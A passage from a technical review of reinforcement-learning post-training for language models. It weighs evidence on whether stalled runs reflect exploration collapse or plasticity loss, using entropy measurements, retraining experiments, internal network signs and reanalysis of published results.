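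Such a loss barely changes mean token entropy. Among valid solutions in the GRPO run, the entropy of the first step fell from 1.585 to 0.760 nats. Averaged over a 1,000-token answer, a fall of this size would lower the mean by less than 0.001 nats. Measuring entropy at the first step alone would make the loss much easier to detect.

Zhou and Li found a similar pattern on six mathematics benchmarks, using the first calculation in an answer as a rougher equivalent of the first step. RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@1 from 37.9 to 51.0 per cent, but its pass@64 only from 75.4 to 76.0 per cent. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30 per cent. The narrowing is not always this large. In the OLMo-3 7B series, the RLVR stage raised pass@1 from 50.8 to 61.3 per cent, while the same entropy fell by only 10 per cent.

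These results are good evidence of exploration collapse, but they do not rule out plasticity loss. Giving a policy the first step tests what it can already do without updating the network, so it can't show how well the network would learn.

### Reading the measurements together

Looking at several measurements together can narrow down why a run has stalled. The interpretations below follow from the evidence above, but nobody has tested them as a set of diagnostic rules. They apply to runs in which a program marks each answer in a group as right or wrong.

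| Readings | What they suggest | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| High reward, mostly all-correct groups, stable pass@k | The policy has mastered most of the training problems | Try harder problems |
| Low reward, mostly all-wrong groups, varied answers | The problems are too hard | Sample several hundred answers per problem |
| Low reward, mostly all-wrong groups, nearly identical answers, pass@k below the starting model's | Exploration collapse | Supply the first steps of known solutions |
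| Higher pass@1, stable pass@k, lower entropy at the first step | Fewer ways of solving the same problems | Count strategies in equal numbers of correct answers |
| Stable token entropy, falling mutual information | Template collapse | Compare the reasoning for different prompts |
| Many zero-variance groups, divergence from the reference falling toward zero | The KL penalty is pulling the policy back | Continue from the same checkpoint with β at zero |
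| Sudden fall in reward, answers at the length limit, few final answers | The policy no longer finishes its answers | Read the samples and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Many groups with both right and wrong answers, normal gradients and updates, no rise in reward | Possible plasticity loss, though noisy rewards or interference between problems could look the same | Train the policy and its starting checkpoint on the same correct answers |

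## Retraining tests: can a collapsed policy still learn?

Monitoring can show that a policy has narrowed, but testing whether its network can still learn requires further training. Several teams have retrained narrowed policies on the same kind of problem or on a new task. In nearly all of these experiments, the policy learned from its own samples, so a bad result could mean either that the samples were poor or that the network learned poorly from them.

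### More SFT, worse reinforcement learning

Aphale and Liu used SFT to narrow their policies. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions and saved five checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint with the same 400 steps of GRPO on about 1,100 other problems, with groups of eight and no KL penalty.

The policies were tested every 50 steps on 40 short programming tasks, with 20 samples per task. A larger evaluation before and after reinforcement learning used 128 samples on each of the same tasks. The table gives averages over three seeds. Its entropy column covers only the first token of the answer.

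| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | pass@10 before RL, larger evaluation | pass@10 after RL, larger evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

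Developers often start reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint with the highest pass@1. Here they would have chosen the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, which had the lowest peak during reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, all five checkpoints could solve a similar share of problems within 64 attempts, with pass@64 between 0.897 and 0.932.

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B showed no such inversion under the same recipe. Its peak pass@10 was between 0.861 and 0.891 at all four depths of SFT, and reinforcement learning produced small gains at every depth in the larger evaluation. The model began with a pass@1 of 0.351 to 0.413, about twice that of the Qwen checkpoints.

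Results from other papers are mixed too. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning produced smaller gains after very long SFT. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025), reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between checkpoints with different amounts of SFT but hardly changed their ranking.

The larger evaluation also shows a much smaller gap between the Qwen checkpoints. After reinforcement learning, the shallowest and deepest checkpoints scored 0.597 and 0.553, a difference of fewer than two tasks out of 40. In the regular tests of one seed, they had finished at about 0.78 and 0.33. Both evaluations estimate the same quantity without bias, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy, and the two procedures probably differed in some other way.

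In the larger evaluation, pass@10 fell during reinforcement learning for every Qwen checkpoint. The drop was 0.067 for the checkpoint with the least SFT and 0.148 for the one with the most. Longer SFT therefore still seems to have increased the drop, but by less than the peak scores suggest.

### The five-stage cycle

Aphale and Liu explain the decline as a cycle that reinforces itself:

1. Long SFT lowers the policy's entropy.
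2. The answers in each group become nearly identical, and pass@1 falls toward zero. In the seed they describe in detail, the deepest checkpoint fell from 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200.
3. Rewards within a group rarely differ. At a success rate of 0.020, 85 per cent of groups have zero variance.
4. The gradient almost vanishes, so the policy can't move toward correct answers.
5. Leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, damage the policy further.

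The third and fourth stages follow from how GRPO calculates advantages, but the timing does not fit the full cycle. Most groups of eight have zero variance only when the success rate is below 0.083. The deepest checkpoint fell from 0.187 to 0.085 by step 50, still just above that threshold. By the same formula, about half or more of its groups still produced a gradient while it lost more than half of its success rate. The threshold explains the policy's continued low success rate better than its initial decline.

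Similar answers don't explain the fall either, because a policy can give the same correct answer every time. The momentum and weight decay in the fifth stage are also too weak to explain it. Momentum fades within a few dozen steps, and at the learning rate of one millionth used here, even a fairly strong weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the weights by only 0.004 per cent in 400 steps. It seems more likely that some of the updates were harmful, perhaps because training on some problems interfered with others, but the experiment did not test this.

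The policy was not completely frozen either, since its pass@10 fell from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, then rose to 0.331 by step 400. The share of zero-variance groups is also uncertain, because Aphale and Liu calculated it from success on the test tasks. They chose training problems that a checkpoint from the middle of the series had solved in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts, so mixed groups may have been more common in training than on the test tasks.

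Entropy before reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of +0.69 with peak pass@10, and pass@1 had a rank correlation of −0.75 with it. Both measures changed with the length of SFT, so the correlations can't show which of them mattered. One seed also broke the entropy pattern, because its 3.8-epoch checkpoint had higher entropy than its 1.9-epoch checkpoint (0.192 against 0.163 nats) but a much lower peak pass@10 (0.585 against 0.765).

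### Two failed rescues

If low entropy was the cause, restoring or protecting entropy should have helped. Aphale and Liu tried two ways of doing this, with one seed each.

They first added a KL penalty with β = 0.01. Peak pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.461 for the deepest checkpoint and from 0.824 to 0.684 for the shallowest. If the reference was the SFT checkpoint, as is usual, the deepest policy had little variety for the penalty to preserve. They tried only one value of β, and a weaker penalty might have done less harm.

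The second attempt used label smoothing on the 5.8-epoch checkpoint. Ordinary SFT trains the model to give all the probability to the next token of the example answer. Label smoothing at 0.1 instead spreads a tenth of the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, which raises entropy. Pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose from 0.187 to 0.600, the highest in the study, but peak pass@10 during reinforcement learning was 0.214, the lowest.

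Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient, because smoothing adds probability to useless tokens as well as useful ones. But their formal explanation assumes that smoothing lowers the success rate, and the measured rate more than tripled. At a success rate of 0.6, the formula predicts that less than 2 per cent of groups have zero variance, so the run should be healthy according to the threshold.

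The two scores are also hard to reconcile. Pass@10 can't be lower than pass@1 on the same tasks, so the policy must have lost most of its ability within the first 50 steps, unless the two tests used different settings, such as different sampling. A model that matched the smoothed targets exactly would pick a random token about once every ten tokens, or about 40 times in a typical 400-token answer. The scores would therefore be very different if only one test excluded unlikely tokens.

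The failed rescue attempts therefore don't show that the network had lost its ability to learn, because neither gave the deepest checkpoint good solutions to learn from. One kept the policy close to a narrow reference, and the other may have filled its samples with noise.

### Moving to a second task

Petrenko and colleagues used reinforcement learning for both stages. They trained Qwen3-8B on 563 competition mathematics problems, then took the best checkpoint and continued training it on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. They also ran the tasks in the opposite order. The algorithms were GRPO, DAPO and REPO-R, a version of GRPO that adjusts advantages to keep entropy near its starting level.

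In both orders, the GRPO policies did worse in the second stage than the policies that had kept their entropy. The curves are averages over three seeds. The table gives each algorithm's scores on AIME 2024 for mathematics and on the standard AppWorld test when training started from the original model.

| First task | Algorithm | Score | Entropy change at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GRPO | 45% | −47% |
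| Mathematics | DAPO | 43% | +158% |
| Mathematics | REPO-R | 45% | +91% |
| AppWorld | GRPO | 46% | −64% |
| AppWorld | DAPO | 51% | +40% |
| AppWorld | REPO-R | 49% | −9% |

After training on mathematics, the three policies had almost the same score but very different entropy, so a good score on the first task did not guarantee a good starting point for the second. The GRPO checkpoints had narrowed but not collapsed completely, since they kept 53 per cent of their original entropy after mathematics and 36 per cent after AppWorld.

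Petrenko and colleagues attribute the poor second stage to a loss of exploration. But each policy apparently kept the same algorithm in both stages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the checkpoint from the effect of the second-stage algorithm. GRPO also had the lowest AppWorld score when it started from the original model, so it might have finished last in an AppWorld second stage even from an undamaged checkpoint. Training on AppWorld first and mathematics second gives better evidence that the first stage mattered, because GRPO did as well as the others on mathematics when it started from the original model. Running both GRPO and REPO-R from each first-stage checkpoint would separate the two effects.

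Training on an earlier task can either reduce or increase exploration in a later one. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), training on mathematics first led to lower entropy on chat prompts than training on chat alone. When chat came first, the policy entered mathematics training with higher entropy and reached a better mathematics score.

### A company's continued-training runs

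Applied Compute, a company that builds custom models for businesses, ran a similar experiment on a larger model. In *Continued Training with Entropy Preserving RL*, Becker, Philips and Garg (2026) describe training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for 100 steps on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents. They then continued training on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions. They do not say how many seeds they used, and the company has an interest in methods that make repeated training work.

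GRPO lowered entropy from about 0.24 to 0.05 nats per token in the first stage, while REPO-R held it at around 0.26. Both reached similar rewards on tau2-bench. On IFBench, the GRPO policy improved at first, then got worse and finished at about 0.61. The REPO-R policy kept improving.

The early improvement on the new task shows that the network had not lost all its plasticity, even though the policy's entropy on its first task was only 0.05 nats. Entropy also rose briefly when the new task began, which shows that a policy can be nearly deterministic on one kind of prompt and less so on another. The later decline coincided with another fall in entropy, but that doesn't establish the cause.

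A third run started from the same REPO-R checkpoint but aimed for a higher entropy, which averaged about 0.30 nats on IFBench. It scored higher than the ordinary REPO-R run at every test from step 189 onward. Since the two runs shared a checkpoint, the difference must come from the new entropy target in the second stage or from chance. This strengthens the objection to comparing policies that differ in both their checkpoint and their second-stage algorithm.

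### When the second task stalls

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained policies on mathematics or physics, then started a new reinforcement-learning run on HoVer-hard, in which the model writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. They compared these policies with a model that had not trained on the first task.

The performance of the policy trained on mathematics dropped to nearly zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run, while the base model learned the task. A severe loss of plasticity could explain this, but so could a lack of rewards. On a separate graph path-finding puzzle, a model with no earlier reinforcement learning also stayed near zero for about 250 steps because it almost never earned a reward. The mathematics policy also came from a base model that Tiwari and colleagues had fine-tuned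 themselves, which followed instructions less well than the standard Qwen3-8B.

The policy trained on physics, which started from the standard model, reached 19.9 per cent on HoVer-hard, close to the 19.7 per cent that reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard alone achieved in another experiment. Earlier reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always leave a network much less able to learn.

A longer experiment trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps each on HoVer, CodeIO (predicting the output of a program) and physics. HoVer went well, but CodeIO accuracy barely rose and finished at 20.4 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues tried several changes to the recipe:

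| Change | Final CodeIO accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20.4% |
| Mixing in problems from earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| KL penalty toward the base model (β = 0.001) | 20.2% |
| A newly optimised prompt at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| Prompts that keep changing during training | 40.6% |

A new prompt changes what the policy samples but not the network's weights. The large improvement therefore suggests that the network was still usable and that its samples had been the problem. But the new prompt may simply have made the task easier. On the base model, an optimised prompt raised CodeIO accuracy from 22.8 to 30.2 per cent without any training, about half the improvement in the table. We would need the policy's accuracy with the new prompt at the start of the CodeIO stage to measure what it learned after the prompt changed.

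Reversing the task order gives stronger evidence. The policy trained on physics, then CodeIO, then HoVer again did poorly on CodeIO, finishing at 23.8 per cent, but then reached 49.0 per cent on HoVer. Policies that trained on HoVer first scored 44 to 46 per cent on it at the end of the whole sequence. A network that had generally lost its plasticity by the CodeIO stage should not have learned HoVer so well. The stall seems to have been specific to CodeIO, though this result can't show whether poor samples caused it.

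Ordinary reinforcement learning did not always stall, either. On a sequence of six smaller reasoning tasks, it made progress on every task within that task's 100 steps, though on the last one it levelled off at 80 per cent while the method with changing prompts reached 99.9 per cent.

### Poor samples or a network that learns poorly

In all these experiments, the policy generates its own training data, so the reward curves can't distinguish poor samples from a reduced ability to learn. Comparing entropy doesn't distinguish them either, because a network that has lost plasticity may also have low entropy.

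Plasticity loss and exploration collapse may be connected. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied PPO agents with continuous actions, such as robot movements, and found that the spread of the policy's actions affected several common measures of plasticity loss. A change in such a measure might therefore reflect a narrower policy as well as a change in the network's ability to learn. These agents sample their actions from a bell curve, so the result may not carry over to a language model choosing tokens.

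Giving a stalled policy more of its own samples partly tests whether it can still learn. *BroRL* (2025) started from a ProRL v2 checkpoint that had levelled off after 3,000 steps and increased the number of answers per problem to 512. The policy then scored higher in mathematics, programming and logic than one trained further with the old recipe, and took about 35 fewer hours. The network could therefore still learn when given more of its own answers. But there is no sign that this policy's entropy had collapsed, and larger groups also make the gradient less noisy.

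Another practical response is to return to an earlier checkpoint instead of retraining the collapsed policy. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to do research with text and images, does this when entropy collapses. It also restores the optimiser's state, then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. This extended useful training, but it can't show whether the collapsed policy would have recovered under the same settings. Training the collapsed checkpoint with those settings as well would test that.

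### The missing control

None of these experiments included the test adapted from Nikishin and colleagues' data swap. That test trains the collapsed policy and its starting checkpoint on the same good answers from an outside source. Training on outside answers also avoids the small gradients that a peaked policy receives from reinforcement learning. In the earlier three-approach example, when the best approach had a probability of 0.01, the average policy gradient on its logit was 0.005. SFT on an example of that approach gives the same logit a gradient of 0.99.

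The control for Petrenko and colleagues' experiment would use successful AppWorld transcripts to train both the original Qwen3-8B and the version already trained on mathematics with GRPO, with the same optimiser and number of steps for each. The original model could generate these transcripts through repeated attempts. Testing both models on held-out transcripts would show how well each had learned.

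The collapsed policy would probably start with a higher error, so it is fairer to compare how many steps each network needs to go from one fixed error to a lower one than to compare their final errors. If the collapsed policy needed many more steps, even after tuning its learning rate, that would be evidence of plasticity loss. Both networks could then return to reinforcement learning with the same algorithm, to see whether training on the supplied answers had restored progress.

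A limited search found no study that ran this control on a language model whose policy had collapsed during reinforcement learning. The closest result may be the classification experiment by Razin and colleagues, where reinforcement learning failed to teach a network labels it seldom gave, but SFT taught them quickly. However, that network's outputs had narrowed through SFT rather than reinforcement learning, and it only had to choose a label.

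*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained language models at length on other text or tasks, then used SFT to teach them new ones. After a sequence of SFT tasks, plasticity loss was weak and hard to see in the training error, but token entropy clearly differed from that of models trained directly on the later tasks. When a long period of further pretraining came before SFT, resetting the layer that produces the logits generally recovered part of the lost plasticity. The models had therefore lost some ability to learn even from supplied answers, but they had not undergone reinforcement learning before these tests.

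*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test that gives models a fixed amount of training on unfamiliar tasks after each stage of SFT. It also measures whether changes in the models' internal representations predict how easily they learn. Replacing an earlier SFT stage with reinforcement learning that ends in entropy collapse would provide the missing control.

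## Evidence from inside the network

If a collapsed policy has also lost plasticity, the damage might be visible in its weights or layer outputs. Researchers have proposed several signs of such damage, mostly from work on small networks. Some of these signs also appear in language models, but they don't reliably correlate with how well a model learns.

### Four signs of plasticity loss

A neuron is a unit that computes one of a layer's outputs, and a dormant neuron is one whose output stays close to zero. To find dormant neurons, researchers average each neuron's absolute output over many inputs and divide by the average for the whole layer:

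$$
s_i=\frac{\mathbb E_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb E_x|h_k(x)|}.
$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of neuron i on input x, and H is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron counts as dormant if its score is below a small threshold, such as 0.01. If the layer's average is 0.5, a neuron that averages 0.004 has a score of 0.008 and is dormant.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* that this count can mislead in networks with parallel branches, normalisation layers or certain activation functions, all of which modern language models have. In a robot-control network with branches and normalisation, the count missed neurons that received little gradient and flagged others that still received a lot. The researchers recommend measuring each neuron's gradient instead. In RLVR, however, the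 gradient also depends on the rewards in the batch, so a healthy neuron may receive little gradient because the rewards in most groups have zero variance.

Effective rank measures how many independent directions contribute substantially to a matrix. The matrix's singular values give the strength of each direction, and the effective rank is the smallest number of singular values whose sum exceeds a chosen share of the total, such as 90 per cent. At that threshold, singular values of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 give an effective rank of 3, while 9.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1. If a layer's outputs have a low effective rank, the layer has few distinct features for telling inputs apart.

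Weight growth can slow learning in networks with normalisation. Doubling all the weights directly before a normalisation layer leaves the layer's output unchanged. An update of the same size then changes the direction of the weights only about half as much, so it has about half the effect.

The fourth sign concerns the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope changes in each direction. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the learning rate must stay below 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, the optimiser needs about 6,900 steps to halve its distance from the optimum in the flatter direction. Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep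 Continual Learning* that networks that failed on a new task had already lost most of their meaningful curvature directions when the task began. Keeping the rank of the features high and the weights small preserved plasticity in their supervised and reinforcement-learning tests.

### Over-trained SFT models

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this kind. They trained EvoLM-4B on 100,000 mathematics examples with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, so that the effects of long training would show fully. They then ran the same GRPO recipe, with groups of eight and β at 0.001, separately from checkpoints taken after 2 and 32 epochs. The average score in the table gives equal weight to five mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

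| | 2 epochs of SFT | 32 epochs of SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT training error | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy before RL (nats per token) | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 pass@1 before RL | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Further gain from pass@k before RL (points) | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Average score before RL | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average score after RL | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| Gradient norm during RL | Smaller | Larger |
| Weight changes during RL | Larger | Smaller |

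As in Aphale and Liu's Qwen runs, the checkpoint that scored higher before reinforcement learning finished lower.

Long SFT also moved a small subset of weights very far from the base model. Reinforcement learning then changed the weights much less than SFT had, so it did not undo these shifts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the over-trained model sits in a sharp region of the loss surface, but they infer this from spikes in the weight changes and large gradient norms rather than from a measurement of the Hessian.

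### Large gradients but small weight changes

The over-trained policy had about an eighth of the other policy's entropy, yet its gradient norm was larger throughout training. These results conflict with the simple explanation that a peaked policy stops learning because its gradient vanishes.

Noise from sampling does not resolve the conflict by itself. When a policy samples one token, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the logits has an average squared length of

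$$
\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,\|\nabla_z\log\pi(a)\|^2=1-\sum_a\pi(a)^2.
$$

With two tokens, this is 0.5 when they are equally likely and 0.02 when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The sampled gradients on the logits therefore also tend to shrink as the policy becomes more peaked, although a few are large.

The increase more likely arises in the step from the logits back to the weights. If long SFT made the logits much more sensitive to the weights, the gradient on the weights could grow while the gradient on the logits shrank. Shen's entropy bound does not exclude this because it applies to the logits. The gradient norm would also rise if the gradients from different answers in a batch cancelled each other less.

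A larger gradient does not always produce a larger step. In the mathematics runs, Liu and colleagues scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1.0 to a norm of 1.0. Gradients with logged norms of 2 and 20 would therefore both have a norm of 1.0 when they reached the optimiser. Adam's rescaling removes most of the remaining differences in size.

Gradient clipping and Adam can make the steps equal, but something else must make the over-trained model's steps smaller. Inconsistent gradient directions are a plausible cause. Over 400 steps, Adam moves a weight by about 400 times the learning rate if its gradient always has the same sign and size, but the net movement is typically only about 20 times the learning rate if the sign is random. Noisy rewards or interference between problems could make the directions inconsistent. Occasional gradient spikes could also make later steps smaller by inflating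 Adam's running averages.

Comparing the directions of the gradients from successive batches would test this explanation. If they varied more in the over-trained model than in the other model, that would account for both the large norms and the small weight changes. The paper reports the gradient norms but not this comparison.

Even then, the cause might not be plasticity loss as defined here. Liu and colleagues use "plasticity" for a model's capacity to improve through later reinforcement learning, so a lack of varied samples would also count as plasticity loss. Both checkpoints learned from their own answers, and the paper doesn't compare how well the two learn from the same good answers.

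### Blending with the base model and resetting neurons

Their repair method, Rejuvenation, changes the over-trained checkpoint before reinforcement learning begins. It first blends every weight with the base model's:

$$
\theta_{\text{fused}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{over}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}},
$$

with α at 0.5. This halves every change that SFT made.

The second step looks for neurons that make the model overconfident. The method compares the base and over-trained models on sample answers and picks the positions where the two models' entropies differ most. It then estimates how much each neuron contributes to the logit of the correct next token, selects the top 1 per cent for each position, and resets those neurons to their base-model weights. Many of the selected neurons are in attention layers near the end of the network, and the selected positions are mostly logical connectives.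 The whole procedure takes about three minutes on one GPU.

| Starting checkpoint | Before RL | After RL | Mathematics after RL | General benchmarks after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 32 epochs of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| 32 epochs, blended only | – | 17.0 | 19.3 | 14.8 |
| 32 epochs, blended and reset | 5.4 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 15.3 |

The repaired model gained 12.1 points from reinforcement learning, far more than any other model, but part of that gain only recovered performance lost in the repair. Its final score, which is the better measure, was half a point higher than that of the model with 2 epochs of SFT.

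Blending accounts for most of the benefit. The evidence for the neuron reset is weaker, because its effect depended on how many neurons were reset. Resetting the top 0.5 per cent of neurons gave a final score of 16.7, slightly worse than blending alone, while 1 per cent gave 17.5 and 4 per cent gave 15.6. Liu and colleagues also compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, and they did not report the variation between repeated runs.

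Results were less clear for Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. After reinforcement learning on the retail tasks, the over-trained model scored 70.3 per cent on them, the repaired model 77.0 and the moderately trained model 78.3. On the airline tasks, the over-trained model did best, scoring 19.9 per cent, followed by the repaired model at 17.5 and the moderately trained model at 16.1. The paper's text describes the repaired model as matching or beating the moderately trained one on both sets of tasks, although it scored 1.3 points lower on the retail tasks.

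Resetting the neurons visibly raised entropy at the selected positions, and Liu and colleagues report that blending also restored much of the lost entropy. The repaired policy could therefore have improved more because it sampled more varied answers, because its network learned better from each answer, or both.

### Dormant neurons under heavy data reuse

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, counted dormant neurons during training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers instead of using a policy gradient. By default, they reused each batch of problems for three rounds of training.

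Their method, Reset Replay, moves part of the network halfway back to its initial weights before each round. It also mixes in some of the original training answers and an SFT objective. The table gives the percentage of dormant neurons in two 3-billion-parameter models. Here a neuron counts as dormant if its output varies very little between tokens compared with the rest of its layer.

| Training step | Llama, DPO | Llama, Reset Replay | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, Reset Replay |
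|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| 40 | 44.6 | 7.3 | 43.9 | 31.4 |
| 80 | 54.2 | 15.9 | 22.8 | 15.1 |
| 120 | 57.3 | 13.2 | 36.1 | 13.5 |
| 160 | 59.5 | 9.3 | 27.3 | 13.0 |
| 200 | 59.1 | 16.9 | 25.6 | 13.0 |

In Llama, the rise under ordinary DPO is large and lasting. The paper describes the rise as monotonic in both models, but Qwen's share peaked at step 40 and then fell unevenly to 25.6 per cent.

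In Llama, the distance from the initial weights had nearly levelled off by step 120 under ordinary DPO, although the paper describes this distance as exploding under that method. At step 200 it was almost the same with Reset Replay (0.909) as without (0.908), even though the two models had very different shares of dormant neurons.

In another experiment, modeled on Nikishin and colleagues' test of early overfitting, the researchers trained a Llama model 200 times on one small batch and then on the rest of the data. Its score on mathematics questions never caught up with a normally trained model's. This could be plasticity loss, but the repeated training may also have erased mathematical knowledge that the later data did not replace.

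Reset Replay raised Llama's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 28.4 per cent, compared with 27.2 per cent for DPO with the same number of rounds but no resets. The method also changes the data and the objective, so resets may not account for the whole gain. In Qwen, a stronger KL penalty produced a score of 39.6 per cent, close to Reset Replay's 39.9 per cent. That small advantage is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 37.95 per cent for what appears to be the same Reset Replay setup. The gap between the two Reset Replay scores comes almost entirely from about four competition problems.

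GRPO runs usually sample new answers for each batch and make far fewer passes over them. Liu, Wang and colleagues say the use of their method in PPO or RLVR remains underexplored. Their counts suggest that heavy reuse of preference data can make neurons dormant, but they give no estimate for a typical RLVR run.

### Long pretraining

The clearest measurements of plasticity loss in language models come from pretraining. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. The models learned eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times.

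After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages. They measured the area under the copy's error curve, where a larger area meant slower learning, and then discarded the copy. They also cleared the optimiser's state at the start of each task, which rules out outdated running averages as the cause of any slowdown.

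Training on other languages at first helped most models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at learning it. The effect was small, and differences between the training languages often hid it, so the researchers had to smooth the curves to find the turning point. The area for the 314-million-parameter model fell by more than 1.5 per cent before it began to rise.

For a model with P parameters, the fitted turning point comes after

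$$
T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}
$$

language tasks of 5 billion tokens each. The formula gives about 138 tasks, or 690 billion tokens, for the 314-million model. Doubling the number of parameters delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8. For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts turning points at about 1.8 and 9 trillion tokens, but these are extrapolations well beyond the largest model tested.

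Models can lose plasticity even without a change of task. Models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters also lost it when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. The 27-million-parameter model took longer to perform worse than at its first test, 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion.

None of the internal signs consistently matched plasticity loss. In the 106-million model, the average size of the weights fell for 12 cycles after learning had begun to deteriorate. In the 53-million model, the weights grew for seven cycles while learning was still improving. More than 95 per cent of the neurons in one layer of that model were dormant, but the 12-million model, which had the most severe plasticity loss of the three models examined closely, showed no rise in dormant neurons after the fifth cycle. Measures of how narrowly or evenly attention was spread over the text were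 also inconsistent.

### Overtraining and fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in a larger model. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks. They did not see this effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results are consistent with Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' extrapolation, though the two teams measured different things.

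Springer and colleagues propose a mechanism that is nearly the opposite of rigidity, in which over-trained weights are easy to change but each change destroys more of what the model already knew. They added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models at different stages of pretraining, and the noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

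Their analysis of a two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. The network learns features in order of strength, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining error by σ², but it also makes the network more vulnerable to noise, which adds about 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise. Once σ falls below 2dγ², each new feature adds more error than it removes. A smaller learning rate in fine-tuning reduces the damage, but sometimes the network then learns the new task less well.

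Greater sensitivity to weight changes would also be consistent with the large gradients reported in *When RL Fails after SFT*. But the two studies examined different kinds of training, and Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work.

### Smaller reinforcement-learning systems

Internal signs of plasticity loss were inconsistent even in small agents. Juliani and Ash measured five signs in PPO agents that moved through mazes, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Larger weights and more dead neurons (neurons that never activate) were associated with worse learning. Gradient size and weight-update size, each considered alone, had no significant relationship with learning. When the researchers analysed all five signs together, weight size and gradient size predicted performance on the training mazes, but only the number of dead neurons predicted performance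 on new mazes.

Resetting the final layer failed under all three kinds of task change. Normalisation layers helped on the training mazes but not always on new ones. Continually pulling all the weights slightly back toward their initial distribution worked better, especially when combined with normalisation. This fits the idea that drift in the weights contributes to plasticity loss, although these experiments don't identify the cause.

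The link that Grieco and colleagues found between a policy's spread and these signs follows from how their PPO agents choose actions. Each action is $a=\mu+\sigma\xi$, where μ is the network's output, σ is the spread of the policy and ξ is random noise. The gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the network's weights is

$$
\nabla_\phi\log\pi(a)=\frac{1}{\sigma}J^\top\xi,
$$

where φ is the weights and J measures how strongly μ responds to them. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1 and J stays the same, this gradient becomes ten times larger. The sharpness grows roughly with 1/σ², so it becomes about a hundred times larger, and the curvature concentrates in a limited number of directions. In a simulated robot arm, the researchers reset σ to its initial value every 500 iterations, and the gradient norm and sharpness changed with it at close to the predicted rates.

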